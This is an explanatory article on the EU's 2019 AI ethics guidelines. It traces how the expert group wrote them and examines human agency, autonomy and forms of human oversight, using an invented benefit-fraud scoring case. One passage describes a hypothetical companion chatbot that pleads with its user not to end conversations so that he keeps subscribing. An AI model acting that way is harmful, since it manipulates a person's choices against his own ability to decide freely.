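# How AI ethics guidelines define human agency, transparency and accountability

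## What AI ethics guidelines are and how the EU expert group wrote its own

An AI ethics guideline is a non-binding document that sets out principles for building and using artificial intelligence (AI). Most guidelines name a few values, such as fairness, safety and transparency, and describe, in varying detail, what organisations should do to respect them. Companies, research groups, government agencies and international bodies all write them. Disregarding a guideline is not in itself illegal, though the same conduct may well breach a law on the same subject.

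Lawyers class such guidelines as soft law, meaning rules that have no legal force but still influence conduct and later legislation. Hard law consists of the statutes, regulations and treaties that courts and authorities can enforce. Soft law can later become hard law, for instance when a legislature adopts its wording. Something similar happened with the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019 ("the 2019 guidelines"), which a group of experts wrote for the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), the Commission used five of the guidelines' seven requirements when it proposed a regulation on AI two years later, and explained in a footnote that it had left out the other two because they were too vague for a legal act.

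### Why so many guidelines appeared from about 2016

In 2016 Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to interest the EU in the ethics of AI. He later recalled that many people told him he was wasting his time, EUobserver reported. By the end of 2018, governments inside and outside the EU had begun work on the subject. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) lists Denmark, Finland, the United Kingdom and Germany among the European states, and Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai among the governments outside the EU. International organisations and private initiatives were also drafting principles.

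The technology is part of the explanation. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from large sets of examples, advanced quickly during the 2010s and moved into credit ratings, social media feeds and public administration. Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*, points out that a system trained on records of human behaviour can reproduce the discrimination in those records. He also stresses that legislation is slow because it has to pass through a democratic process, and that AI applications change in the meantime. Experts can draft a guideline in months. Governments that hoped for economic growth from AI had a further reason to prefer guidelines, since they did not want to hold the technology back with excessive regulation.

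A less flattering explanation is what critics call "ethics-washing", in which an organisation signs up to ethical principles in the hope of avoiding binding regulation. Both explanations can be true, and motives surely differed from one author to the next. Larsson finds that guidelines tend to be strong on general aspirations but weak on procedure, and that it is often unclear how they should interact with the legislation they overlap.

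The number of guidelines also became a problem, because a company selling AI products across Europe could not easily tell which set of principles to follow. Smuha writes that the Commission wanted to clear up this confusion when it asked for a single European framework that would build on the existing principles and be concrete enough for practitioners to use.

### The group and its mandate

The European Commission published a call for experts in March 2018, and nearly 500 people and organisations applied. In April it published an AI strategy that combined investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. In June it appointed 52 of the applicants to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence ("the expert group"), according to the Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). It also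 launched the AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone, through which the group could gather outside opinion.

The mandate called for ethics guidelines for organisations that build or use AI, and separate policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and member states. Questions about new legislation belonged in the recommendations, and this division explains much of what the guidelines contain. The Commission had asked for a voluntary text, and an expert group has no power to make binding rules in any case.

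The group's membership was disputed. It also changed over time; the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, for example, held a seat at the start but had left by October 2018. Breton (2022), answering a parliamentary question for the Commission, put the final membership at 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. He defended the industry share by saying that the group needed companies of different sizes and from different sectors. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had a seat in the group, objected to "a majority of business representatives" in its commentary *Laying down the law on AI*. By Breton's figures, industry held 46 per cent of the seats, which is short of a majority, but it was the largest bloc and had almost four times as many seats as civil society. EUobserver describes internal documents indicating that the Commission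 had at first planned for fewer corporate members and more from civil society. The outlet also found that few members were ethicists, and that at least nine of the academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies.

How much this mattered depends on how the group made decisions. Its rules of procedure called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, argues that consensus kept any one camp from imposing its views. She adds that on some of the most heated questions, the group did not split between industry and the rest. Both points are fair, but a consensus rule also lets a determined minority keep things out of a text, and some members later said this happened when the group argued over prohibited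 uses of AI.

### From draft to final text

The group had nine months to write the guidelines and had to prepare its second document at the same time. It met in person nine times. The first draft came out on 18 December 2018. Anyone could comment on it through an online form for six weeks, and more than 500 contributors did. Representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting in January 2019. The group delivered a revised text in March, and the guidelines were published on 8 April.

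Some of the people who commented found the draft too negative about AI, while others found it too optimistic. The experts themselves were divided in much the same way. The longest argument was about whether the guidelines should treat artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system able to learn any intellectual task that a human can) as a risk. The members were still debating this in the last hour of their last meeting.

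Other comments led to substantive changes, and the most important concerned law. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) divided trustworthy AI into technical robustness and an "ethical purpose" that covered fundamental rights, regulation and moral principles. Many commenters complained that this mixed up ethics and law, and that a company might think its legal duties were optional. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text, and the final version treats lawful and ethical as separate components.

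Commenters also asked what to do when two principles conflict. The group added a section on trade-offs, which says that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, an organisation should not go ahead with the system in that form. Readers found the slogan of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" too narrow, because people in Europe need the same protection from systems built elsewhere.

The final guidelines have fewer principles and requirements than the draft. The group dropped one of the draft's five principles, beneficence, the duty to do good, which Smuha counts among the draft's most controversial points. Of the draft's ten requirements, transparency and accountability kept their own headings. The other eight correspond to four paired headings in the final text, and a new requirement on society and the environment brings the total to seven. The pairing that matters for the meaning of human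 agency puts respect for human autonomy and human oversight of AI under one heading, although the person whose autonomy is at stake and the person who oversees the system are often not the same.

All the members signed the guidelines and none wrote a dissent, though the first page carries a note that individual members may not agree with every statement. On the day of publication, the Commission issued a communication, a formal policy statement, in which it supported the seven requirements and encouraged organisations to apply them. The Commission has around 700 expert groups and rarely issues a communication about their reports.

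### How the 2019 guidelines are built

The guidelines move from the abstract to the concrete. They start with the idea of trustworthy AI, which should be lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness is both technical and social, because a system built with good intentions can still cause harm by accident.

The first chapter derives four principles from fundamental rights, mainly those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means that processes should be transparent, and that organisations should be open about the purposes of their systems and able to explain decisions as far as possible.

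The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight
2. Technical robustness and safety
3. Privacy and data governance
4. Transparency
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. Societal and environmental wellbeing
7. Accountability

The third chapter is an assessment list of questions, grouped by requirement, that an organisation can ask itself about a particular system. A closing section gives examples of beneficial uses of AI and of critical concerns, including covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons.

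Agency, transparency and accountability enter this structure at different levels, as the table shows.

| Idea | Related principle | Requirement | Topics under the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency | Respect for human autonomy | 1. Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights; human agency |
| Human oversight | Respect for human autonomy | 1. Human agency and oversight | Human oversight |
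| Transparency | Explicability | 4. Transparency | Traceability; explainability; communication |
| Accountability | Fairness | 7. Accountability | Auditability; minimising and reporting negative impact; trade-offs; redress |

Agency and transparency each closely match one of the principles, but accountability has no close match and is named only among the requirements. The group linked accountability to fairness, which it said includes a person's ability to contest a decision and seek redress, meaning a corrected decision or compensation.

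### The missing legal part and the voluntary checklist

Although "lawful" comes first among the three components, the guidelines deal only with the other two. The group assumed that everyone who builds or uses AI already complies with the law, and stated that its text was "not meant to provide legal advice". Access Now considered this a serious omission and called on the Commission to map the existing legislation that applies to AI and identify the gaps. Smuha replies to such criticism that much EU regulation already covered AI systems, and that the group addressed the need for new rules in its second document. In that document, from June 2019, the group recommended that legislators consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Her reply answers the charge that the group wanted to avoid legislation. But someone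 who reads only the guidelines will learn what good transparency looks like without learning which disclosures the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, already requires.

The assessment list was the least finished part of the guidelines in April 2019. The group had wanted to test it on a few real cases before publication but ran out of time, so it proposed a pilot. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, organisations could test the list and give feedback through a survey, in interviews or on the AI Alliance forum (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). The revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), appeared on 17 July 2020, according to the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020). The group's mandate ended the same month.

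ALTAI exists as a document and as a prototype web tool. The European Commission describes it as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work. In its draft, the group had warned against treating the exercise as "ticking boxes" and wanted a continuous process of finding problems and improving the system. Access Now was wary of this approach. It accepted open-ended reflection, but only after an organisation has ticked every box for legal and human rights compliance.

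### A benefit-fraud case

An invented example helps show whom AI ethics guidelines concern. A public agency pays social benefits and has too few investigators to check every claim. It buys an AI system from a developer, a software company that trained the system on the agency's records of past claims and fraud. The system scores each new claim for the likelihood of fraud. Claims with high scores go to a caseworker at the agency, who sees the score and the file and approves or refuses a fraud check. If the caseworker approves the check, the claimant has to send more documents and wait longer for the money.

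In AI governance terms, the agency is the deployer and the caseworker is the overseer, who monitors the system and can correct or stop it. The claimant is an affected person, because the system helps to decide about her even though she never uses it and may not know it exists. The expert group wrote its guidelines for "AI practitioners", those who develop, deploy or use AI other than as consumers. That audience clearly includes the developer and the agency but not the claimant, who appears in the guidelines as someone others should protect.

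If the agency works through ALTAI before it switches the system on, the questions may lead it to write down why it chose a particular score threshold, or to tell claimants that software helps select claims for checks. It may also leave half the answers blank, and no authority can penalise it for that. If the claimant wants to challenge the fraud check, she has to rely on data protection, equality and administrative law.

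## Human agency: whose choices the guidelines protect

Human agency is a person's ability to make informed choices of their own and to act on them, including choices about AI. The 2019 guidelines do not formally define the term. The expert group explained it in two short passages: the principle of respect for human autonomy in the first chapter, and a paragraph on human agency under the first of the seven requirements in the second chapter.

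### The clauses on autonomy and agency

Under this principle, people who interact with AI systems must be able to keep "full and effective self-determination over ..." and take part in the democratic process. People who apply for social benefits don't have full self-determination, with or without software, so the clause makes most sense if it means that an AI system should not leave people with less control over their lives than they would otherwise have. The European Commission summarised the requirement in similar terms in April 2019, writing that AI should "not decrease, limit or misguide human autonomy".

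The group then said that AI systems should not subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd people without justification. That qualification applies to the whole list but suits some items better than others. Coercion can be justified, as with a car that won't start for a drunk driver, but justified deception is harder to imagine. The group added that AI should strengthen people's cognitive, social and cultural skills, and that the division of tasks between people and machines should leave meaningful room for human choice.

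The paragraph on agency is more practical. Users should have enough knowledge to understand an AI system "to a satisfactory degree", so that they can make informed decisions about it. Where possible, they should also be able to assess the system for themselves or challenge it. The group covered a person's ability to contest a decision separately, under fairness and accountability. In the benefit-fraud case, a caseworker who doubts a score may want to know which facts in the file raised it. The claimant wants the agency to call off the fraud check, and an explanation of the score is only a step towards that.

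AI systems should also help individuals make better choices in accordance with their own goals. Without the reference to people's own goals, a developer could decide what is good for them.

The last part of the paragraph concerns influence that people cannot easily detect because it works on subconscious processes. The group named unfair manipulation, deception, herding and conditioning, but defined none of them. In their ordinary senses, they work differently:

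- Deception gives a person a false belief.
- Manipulation exploits a weakness in someone's judgement and may use only true information, as when a lender times an offer for the hour at which a customer is most anxious.
- Conditioning builds a habit through repeated reward or punishment.
- Herding moves many people in the same direction, often by showing each of them what the others are doing.

In all four cases the person still chooses, but someone else has tampered with the choice. Transparency protects agency better against deception than against conditioning, because accurate information can correct a false belief but does much less against a habit.

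The group closed the paragraph by placing user autonomy at the centre of a system's functionality and pointing to the legal right not to be subject to certain decisions a machine makes alone.

### How agency differs from autonomy, dignity and oversight

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence often used "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably. Its December 2018 draft gave the principle of autonomy the subtitle "Preserve Human Agency". *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), a paper on which the draft relied, usefully separates "who we can become", which it calls autonomous self-realisation, from "what we can do", which it calls human agency. Autonomy in this sense means living by one's own values and plans, while agency means getting something done in a particular situation.

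A person can know what she wants without being able to act on it. A claimant may want to object to a fraud check, and know why, but have no form, phone number or official for doing so. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) defines agency as the ability to act on purpose and make informed choices, together with real control and the ability to change how things turn out. This definition is stricter than the wording of the guidelines, since an informed choice that changes nothing would not satisfy it.

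Dignity does not depend on the ability to choose. Someone with advanced dementia may have very little agency but has the same dignity as everyone else. According to the draft, people should be free to make choices about their own lives because they have inherent worth, and informed consent is a way to put that freedom into practice. In the final text, the group wrote that respect for dignity means treating people as moral subjects and not merely as objects to be "sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". The benefits agency bought its system to sort and score claimants. The word "merely" allows this, as long as the agency also treats each claimant as a person who can respond.

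Oversight, finally, is an arrangement and not a capacity. The table applies the four ideas to the benefits agency.

| Idea | What it is | How the agency could fail to respect or provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency | The ability to make informed choices and act on them | The claimant has no way to respond before the fraud check delays her money |
| Autonomy | Living by one's own values and plans | Fear of a high score leads people to give up jobs or relationships that might look suspicious |
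| Dignity | The worth of every person, whatever their abilities | Staff treat a high score as all they need to know about a claimant |
| Human oversight | Arrangements for people to monitor, change or stop a system | The caseworker cannot reject a score |

Computer scientists use "agency" in another sense. *Models of Agency in AI Ethics Education* (Peris and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes the standard textbook model, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A rational agent multiplies the value it gives each possible outcome of an action by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Even a thermostat fits this framework. The expert group's own definition of AI fits it too, because it describes systems that choose the best action for reaching a goal someone has given them.

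Peris and Scantamburlo object to applying this model to people because it covers the results of a choice but omits the motives and sense of responsibility behind it. They contrast it with a "volitional" account, which they trace to classical philosophy and virtue ethics. A caseworker might refuse to open a fraud check because the rule behind it seems unjust, but a system with a fixed goal of finding fraud would record only a missed check. Peris and Scantamburlo therefore argue that fixed rules cannot fully capture human agency and oversight, which depend on judgement in context.

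### Who counts as a user

The first requirement opens with a general statement that AI should support human autonomy, partly "by supporting the user's agency" (reproduced in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*). Elsewhere in the guidelines, the group described end-users as those who engage with an AI system directly or indirectly, and everyone else affected by AI as "broader society".

The caseworker is clearly an end-user, but the claimant is harder to classify. She fills in a form that the system later reads, which may count as indirect engagement, but she has never seen the system and did not choose it. The paragraph on human agency does not settle the question because it uses "users" in two senses. The word first refers to people who need tools to understand and interact with a system, which fits the caseworker. By the end, in the reference to automated decisions, it refers to people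 legally affected by a decision, which fits the claimant. The principle includes citizens who neither handle nor make claims only through its mention of the democratic process.

All three exercise agency, but in different ways. The caseworker needs to be free to disagree with the score. The claimant needs to know that software helped select her and to have a chance to give her side. The citizen's choice is whether the agency should score claimants at all.

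Measures that help one group may do nothing for the others, or may harm them. If the agency gives its caseworkers clear explanations and full freedom to depart from the score, a prejudiced caseworker could use this freedom to order more checks on people with foreign names. Requiring caseworkers to follow the score may protect claimants from that prejudice, but it leaves caseworkers only to approve what the software proposes. Voters might support tougher checks, and the claimants' protection would then depend on rights that a majority cannot remove. Viberg and colleagues report a similar conflict in schools, where tutoring software can help students but reduce teachers' agency if its designers leave teachers out.

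The 2020 assessment list, ALTAI, partly fixes this. Its questions refer to "end-users" and "subjects", and the glossary gives a benefits recipient as an example of a subject. An agency that works through the list therefore has to consider the claimant separately from the caseworker.

### What changed when the group merged autonomy and oversight

The December 2018 draft listed human autonomy and human oversight as separate requirements among its ten. The oversight requirement was called "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)", with "autonomy" referring to the machine's. The group reasoned that a system needs more testing and stricter governance the more freely it operates, and more or earlier human intervention the greater its effect on society. The group also held that people who use AI at work should be able to depart from its recommendations.

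The sixth requirement, on human autonomy, covered protecting people affected by AI systems from abuses by governments and companies. It also covered the risk that extreme personalisation could steer people through manipulative "nudging" (small changes in how choices appear that make people more likely to pick one option). Under this requirement, systems that assist a user should promote the user's own preferences and keep the user's wellbeing central, "as explicitly defined by the user her/himself".

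The merger gave oversight a clearer purpose. In the final text, the group explained that oversight helps to ensure that an AI system does not undermine human autonomy or cause other harm, while the draft had mostly tied it to the properties of the machine. But the common heading also makes it easier for an organisation to appoint an overseer, tick off "human agency and oversight", and overlook that the affected person still has no choice. This was harder with the draft, where separate questions asked whether users received the information they needed for a decision "in full self-determination" and whether they could interrogate the system's decisions.

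Other changes in the same passages had more effect than the merger. The draft's principle of autonomy gave consumers and users the right to know that they were dealing with AI, to opt out and to withdraw. Another passage would have had government bodies systematically offer citizens an opt-out from automated treatment of their data. The final principle has no such list. The group kept an opt-out from scoring as an ideal, where possible without harming the person, and otherwise wanted people to have ways to challenge and correct their scores.

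The group also removed workers' right to decide, individually and collectively, how AI systems operate in the workplace, which the draft had included in a footnote. In the final text, the group instead recommended informing and consulting workers and letting them participate. It also softened the passage on individual freedom. The draft required protection from coercion, surveillance, deception and manipulation, whereas the final version refers to "illegitimate" coercion, "unjustified" surveillance and "unfair" manipulation.

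Some of this was probably unavoidable. If claimants could opt out of fraud scoring, those who had committed fraud would be the first to do so, and the draft already listed fraud detection as a legitimate reason for identifying people. The final text is also stronger in places. It adds herding and conditioning to the threats to autonomy, and mental health to the things that deserve protection. But it mostly describes how systems should behave, while the draft came closer to specifying what an affected person could do.

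### Choosing what to delegate

The expert group took its draft principles from AI4People, a project that began in February 2018 with a committee of 12 experts under Luciano Floridi. Four of the 13 people who wrote the project's paper, including Floridi, also sat on the expert group. The paper compared six earlier sets of AI principles, 47 principles in total, with the four classic principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice.

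In medicine, autonomy means that patients decide which treatment to accept, and they usually lose that autonomy involuntarily, through illness. Floridi and colleagues point out that people who adopt AI willingly give up some of their decision-making power. Delegation is often the whole point of the technology, so banning it would make little sense. People should instead keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves, which Floridi and colleagues call "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-to-delegate" model. A person may hand over a decision when there is a good reason, such as better results, but must in principle be able to take it back. Their example is a pilot who can switch off the autopilot.

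The account also requires that people know how an AI system would act in their place, because otherwise they cannot sensibly choose whether to delegate to it. Society should also discuss which tasks it should not delegate at all. Floridi and colleagues recommend settling this through a participatory process that considers public opinion and existing law.

They also reject the idea that a person loses whatever agency a machine gains. Someone who delegates routine work may be able to do more of what matters to them. Viberg and colleagues make the same point about teachers, who could use the time they save by automating feedback to help students understand it.

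The model works best when the person who delegates also lives with the result. A pilot who hands over to the autopilot, for example, is on board the aircraft. In the benefits agency, managers delegated the selection of claims, but claimants bear the consequences. Floridi and colleagues recognise that the power to decide is unequally distributed. They say that whether "we" are the patient who receives the treatment of AI or the doctor who prescribes it depends on who "we" are, since a small fraction of humanity designs technologies that change the lives of almost everyone else. But meta-autonomy alone gives claimants no say in what the agency delegates. To have a say, they need rights against the agency or influence over its policy.

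### Three difficult cases

Suppose a music service learns what a woman listens to and suggests more of the same. After two years her taste has narrowed, and she is happy with the suggestions. By the guidelines' standard, the service helps her make choices in accordance with her goals. But it has also helped form those goals, and neither the draft nor the final text deals with this. Influence alone can't be the problem, because friends and radio stations shape tastes too.

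Floridi and colleagues offer a partial answer with their idea of "self-nudging". A person on a diet who decides not to buy chocolate restricts her later choices, but she chose the restriction herself. Similarly, a listener could tell the service to play unfamiliar music every Sunday. A company that steers her towards whatever keeps her listening longest is not following any such instruction. Her agency seems intact if she could find out how the service steers her and would still accept it.

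This test works better for individuals than for populations. Viberg and colleagues mention the concern that AI could make people's thinking and social experiences more uniform. No single listener would notice such a change or could prevent it by choosing carefully, so herding belongs on the expert group's list as a separate item.

A man who lives alone subscribes to a chatbot that acts as a friend. He knows that it is software, has read about the risks, and likes it. He made an informed choice without being deceived, and agency includes the freedom to make such choices even when others find them sad.

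The draft guidelines listed attachment and influence among the possible consequences of confusing humans with machines, but people can become attached without being confused. Suppose the man's chatbot pleads with him whenever he tries to end a conversation, because its developer found that this keeps subscribers. His first choice was free, but the developer is now making it harder to reverse. That is wrong on the decide-to-delegate model, which requires that a person be able to decide again. The draft's right of withdrawal would have applied directly. The final guidelines cover the case through the clause on manipulation and a passage on social relationships under societal wellbeing, and ALTAI includes a question about attachment and addictive behaviour. All of this justifies objecting to the pleading, but not keeping the man from his chatbot.

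The claimant in the benefit-fraud case may ask the agency to let the software decide alone, without a caseworker looking at her file. An official may once have treated her with contempt, or she may not want a stranger to read about her divorce.

The draft contained a right "to decide to be subject to" AI decision-making, and her request fits that wording surprisingly well. The final guidelines protect people against decisions made by machines alone but give them no right to ask for such a decision. Her own choice now conflicts with the agency's human oversight, which shows that human agency and human oversight are separate even though they share a heading.

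A claimant's objection to human review does not by itself entitle her to avoid it. A public body has to treat like cases alike, and if claimants could choose who judges them, some would choose whichever judge was easier to fool. Caseworkers also catch errors that a claimant cannot foresee when she makes her request. But the public body should still respond to her reasons. It could hide irrelevant personal details from caseworkers or let her request a different caseworker. It does not respect her agency if it simply tells her that human review is for her own good.

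### The objection that this picture is too individual

In all these cases, the person is someone who receives information, forms a preference and acts on it. Some philosophers find this picture too narrow. In *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions*, Battaglia (2026) compares the European approach to AI ethics with Immanuel Kant's ethics, which bases morality on reason and duty and gives moral status to beings able to act on universal laws. Battaglia argues that the structure of both approaches leaves no room for the moral emotions on which responsibility between people depends.

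The argument draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who distinguished two attitudes towards other people. In the participant stance, we see someone as a partner in a relationship and respond with gratitude, resentment or forgiveness. In the objective stance, we see a person as someone to manage or treat. Battaglia would keep human-centred ethics but base it on care and responsibility, and extend its concern to animals and the environment.

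Strawson's distinction fits the benefit-fraud case well. When an agency uses a fraud score, it takes the objective stance toward the claimant and treats her as a risk to manage. She may receive a correct explanation of the score and still resent that nobody spoke to her before treating her as a suspect, a complaint that a list of information rights does not cover.

Viberg and colleagues, who summarise a June 2025 workshop of education researchers in Germany, also question the view that agency belongs to individuals. In one account they describe, agency arises from relations between people, tools and institutions and may not be located in any single person. The workshop participants considered human oversight necessary but insufficient, and warned that excessive monitoring or rigid frameworks could restrict agency. For example, a caseworker's freedom to disagree with a score depends on workload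 and managers' reactions to disagreement, as well as on having an override button.

The expert group had anticipated part of the criticism. In a note to the final guidelines, it wrote that human-centric AI requires the collective societal and constitutional foundations that make individual freedom and dignity possible and meaningful, and does not imply "an unduly individualistic account of the human". Its definition of the human-centric approach also covers the natural environment, other living beings and future generations.

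The note is a fair reply to the charge of individualism, at least in principle. A right to challenge a decision is of little use without courts, advice centres and officials who respond. But the group made little use of this idea in its paragraph on agency, where individuals and users make the choices, and it had removed the draft's footnote on collective decisions by workers. The note also does not answer Battaglia's point about emotions, and the contrast between moral subjects and mere objects in the passage on dignity is itself close to Kant.

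Even so, treating agency as something each individual has offers a practical advantage to people with little power. If agency is spread across a network of staff, software and procedures, a benefits office can claim that the network as a whole leaves enough room for human choice, even when the claimant has none. A claimant who personally holds a right can use it without waiting for the institution to improve.

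## Human oversight: in the loop, on the loop and in command

The 2019 guidelines name three forms of human oversight, which differ in when a person acts and in what that person can decide.

### The three definitions

The expert group defined human-in-the-loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", but added that this "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". Human-on-the-loop is the capability for "human intervention during the design cycle of the system and monitoring ...". Human-in-command is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and to decide when and how to use it. Someone in command may decide against using AI in a given situation, set how much discretion staff have when they work with it, or make sure that a person can override its decisions.

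The group did not explain its admission about the first form, but reasons are easy to find. A bank's payment filter screens far more transactions than its staff could read. An emergency brake that waited for a human's approval would brake too late. The benefits agency has too few investigators to read every claim.

All three definitions describe a capability, so a caseworker who has a reject button but never uses it meets the first definition as fully as one who uses it every day.

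The agency has a human in the loop only for claims with high scores. A caseworker approves each fraud check, but he doesn't see claims with low scores, which go through without review. Those claimants have no reason to complain, but if the system regularly gives low scores to one kind of fraud, or to one group of people, the caseworker has no way to find out, and everyone else bears a larger share of the checks.

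To have people on the loop, the agency needs staff who agree with the developer on which facts the system may use and where to set the threshold, and an analyst who tracks how many checks uncover fraud, and among which groups. The agency's director and, above the director, the responsible minister are in command. They could exclude disability benefits from scoring, or rule that a score alone may never hold up a payment. The expert group also wanted public enforcers, such as an equality authority, to be able to oversee the system within their mandates.

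An organisation can combine these forms of oversight, and ALTAI, the 2020 assessment list, lets it select as many as apply. The forms also depend on each other. For example, a caseworker can reject an AI system's score only because someone in command gave him that power.

### What "on the loop" means elsewhere

Writers on automation mostly use "on the loop" for a supervisor who watches a running system and can step in. Weapons policy uses the term in the same way. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch described human-on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and use force, with an operator able to override them. The US directive on autonomous weapons has a similar definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

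| Form | 2019 guidelines | US weapons directive |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person can intervene in every decision cycle | The weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected |
| On the loop | A person can intervene during design, and monitors operation | An operator can monitor the weapon and halt an engagement |
| In command | A person oversees the system's overall activity and decides when and how to use it | No separate form, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force |
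| Out of the loop | No such form | The weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention |

The military definition of "in the loop" is broad enough to include some "fire and forget" missiles, which find their own way to a target once an operator has chosen it. The military definition of "on the loop" is stricter than the expert group's because it requires someone who can halt the weapon while it operates. The expert group's definition calls for intervention during the design cycle but only monitoring during operation, so an agency could claim to have a human on the loop even if nobody can stop the system while it runs. ALTAI partly makes up for this with a separate question about a stop button.

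The wider definition has some merit, because people make many of the choices that determine how the agency treats a claimant before the system receives her claim. Engineers have long thought about supervision in this way. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory of supervisory control to the work of Thomas Sheridan. In that theory, a supervisor plans the task and teaches the machine before it starts, then monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result.

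Later authors have sometimes overlooked this part of the group's definition. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite the 2019 guidelines but describe human-on-the-loop as the supervision of low-risk systems that run independently, and do not mention design. They assign in-the-loop oversight to medium and high risks, and give financial fraud detection as an example of a task suited to on-the-loop oversight. The expert group did not match forms of oversight to risk levels in this way. The risk of fraud detection also depends on whom it affects, since it can lead a bank to block a card payment for ten minutes or an agency to delay someone's rent money for a month. Kandikatla and Radeljić would probably put the second case in a higher risk class, since their method starts with the impact on people's wellbeing.

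### Can testing replace oversight?

After its three definitions, the expert group adds that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the "more extensive testing and stricter governance is required". The developer and the deployer need to find errors earlier if nobody will be there to catch them.

An organisation can partly substitute testing for human oversight, or oversight for testing, because both reduce the number of errors that reach people. But they find different errors. Suppose an agency's AI system assesses a claimant whose bank statement shows a large deposit, which her relatives sent for a funeral. The agency can use testing to measure how often the system misjudges deposits, while a caseworker who reads the file can see what this one was for. The same caseworker is unlikely to notice that the system flags people in one district twice as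 often as their neighbours, which a simple test would reveal. Testing also cannot give the claimant an official who will listen to her, so in that respect it cannot replace oversight.

Testing can also help to decide which cases need a person's attention. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers instead of a single one. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and calibrates the system on past cases so that the set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α (95 per cent if α is 0.05). If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues report that, in some tasks, people and systems together were more accurate when the person could choose only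 from the proposed set.

At the benefits agency, the possible answers might be "no check", "ask for one document" and "full check", and the caseworker would see only the claims for which more than one answer remained. In its standard form, the guarantee holds only on average, so the error rate may be higher for a small group of claimants. It also requires past cases with known correct answers, and the agency can be certain of the answers only for claims it has investigated.

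The expert group calls for more testing where oversight is weak, but it does not permit less testing where oversight is strong. An agency in a hurry may still switch on a poorly tested system, assuming that a caseworker will catch the mistakes. Under the US weapons directive, the Congressional Research Service explains, a system must both allow appropriate human judgement and pass tests under realistic conditions. It must be tested again whenever machine learning or another cause changes how it operates. If a weapon cannot stay within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Many systems also need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

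The rule is also hard to apply because an organisation has to know how much oversight its staff can exercise in practice, and experiments on human reviewers have given mixed results. If the agency counts its caseworker as a full safeguard when he approves almost everything, it will test the system too little.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, whose fields include computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, begin with the purpose of oversight, which they take to be chiefly the reduction of risk. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if he meets four conditions:

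- **Causal power:** he can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** he knows enough about the situation, including what the risks are and which action would reduce them.
- **Self-control:** he can decide on any of the actions open to him and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** he wants to reduce the risks, and gives suitable weight to other people's interests as he does so.

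Sterz and colleagues say the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The caseworker in the benefit-fraud case could fail to meet any of the four conditions.

The caseworker lacks causal power if his decision changes nothing that matters. For example, the agency's payment software might withhold a claimant's money as soon as a score crosses the threshold. The caseworker could cancel the fraud check, but by then the claimant's rent would already be late. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that only seems to make a difference a "pseudo-option", and distinguish it from a choice that is real but unattractive. If rejecting a score leads to an awkward conversation with a manager, the caseworker still has causal power, but he may not want to use it.

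Epistemic access fails most obviously when the agency shows the caseworker a score without reasons. But he can also have all the relevant facts and misread them. A judge who sees that software rates a defendant as likely to reoffend will tend to notice the facts that fit the rating, an effect psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is for people to form their own view before they see the system's output. This would not currently work in the agency, because only high-scoring claims reach the caseworker, so he knows the result before he opens the file. The agency would have to mix in low-scoring claims and conceal which were which. That would take working time, but it would also show how much fraud the system misses.

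Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it, reduces what a human overseer learns from a file. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is most likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to focus on other things. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this can turn into what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

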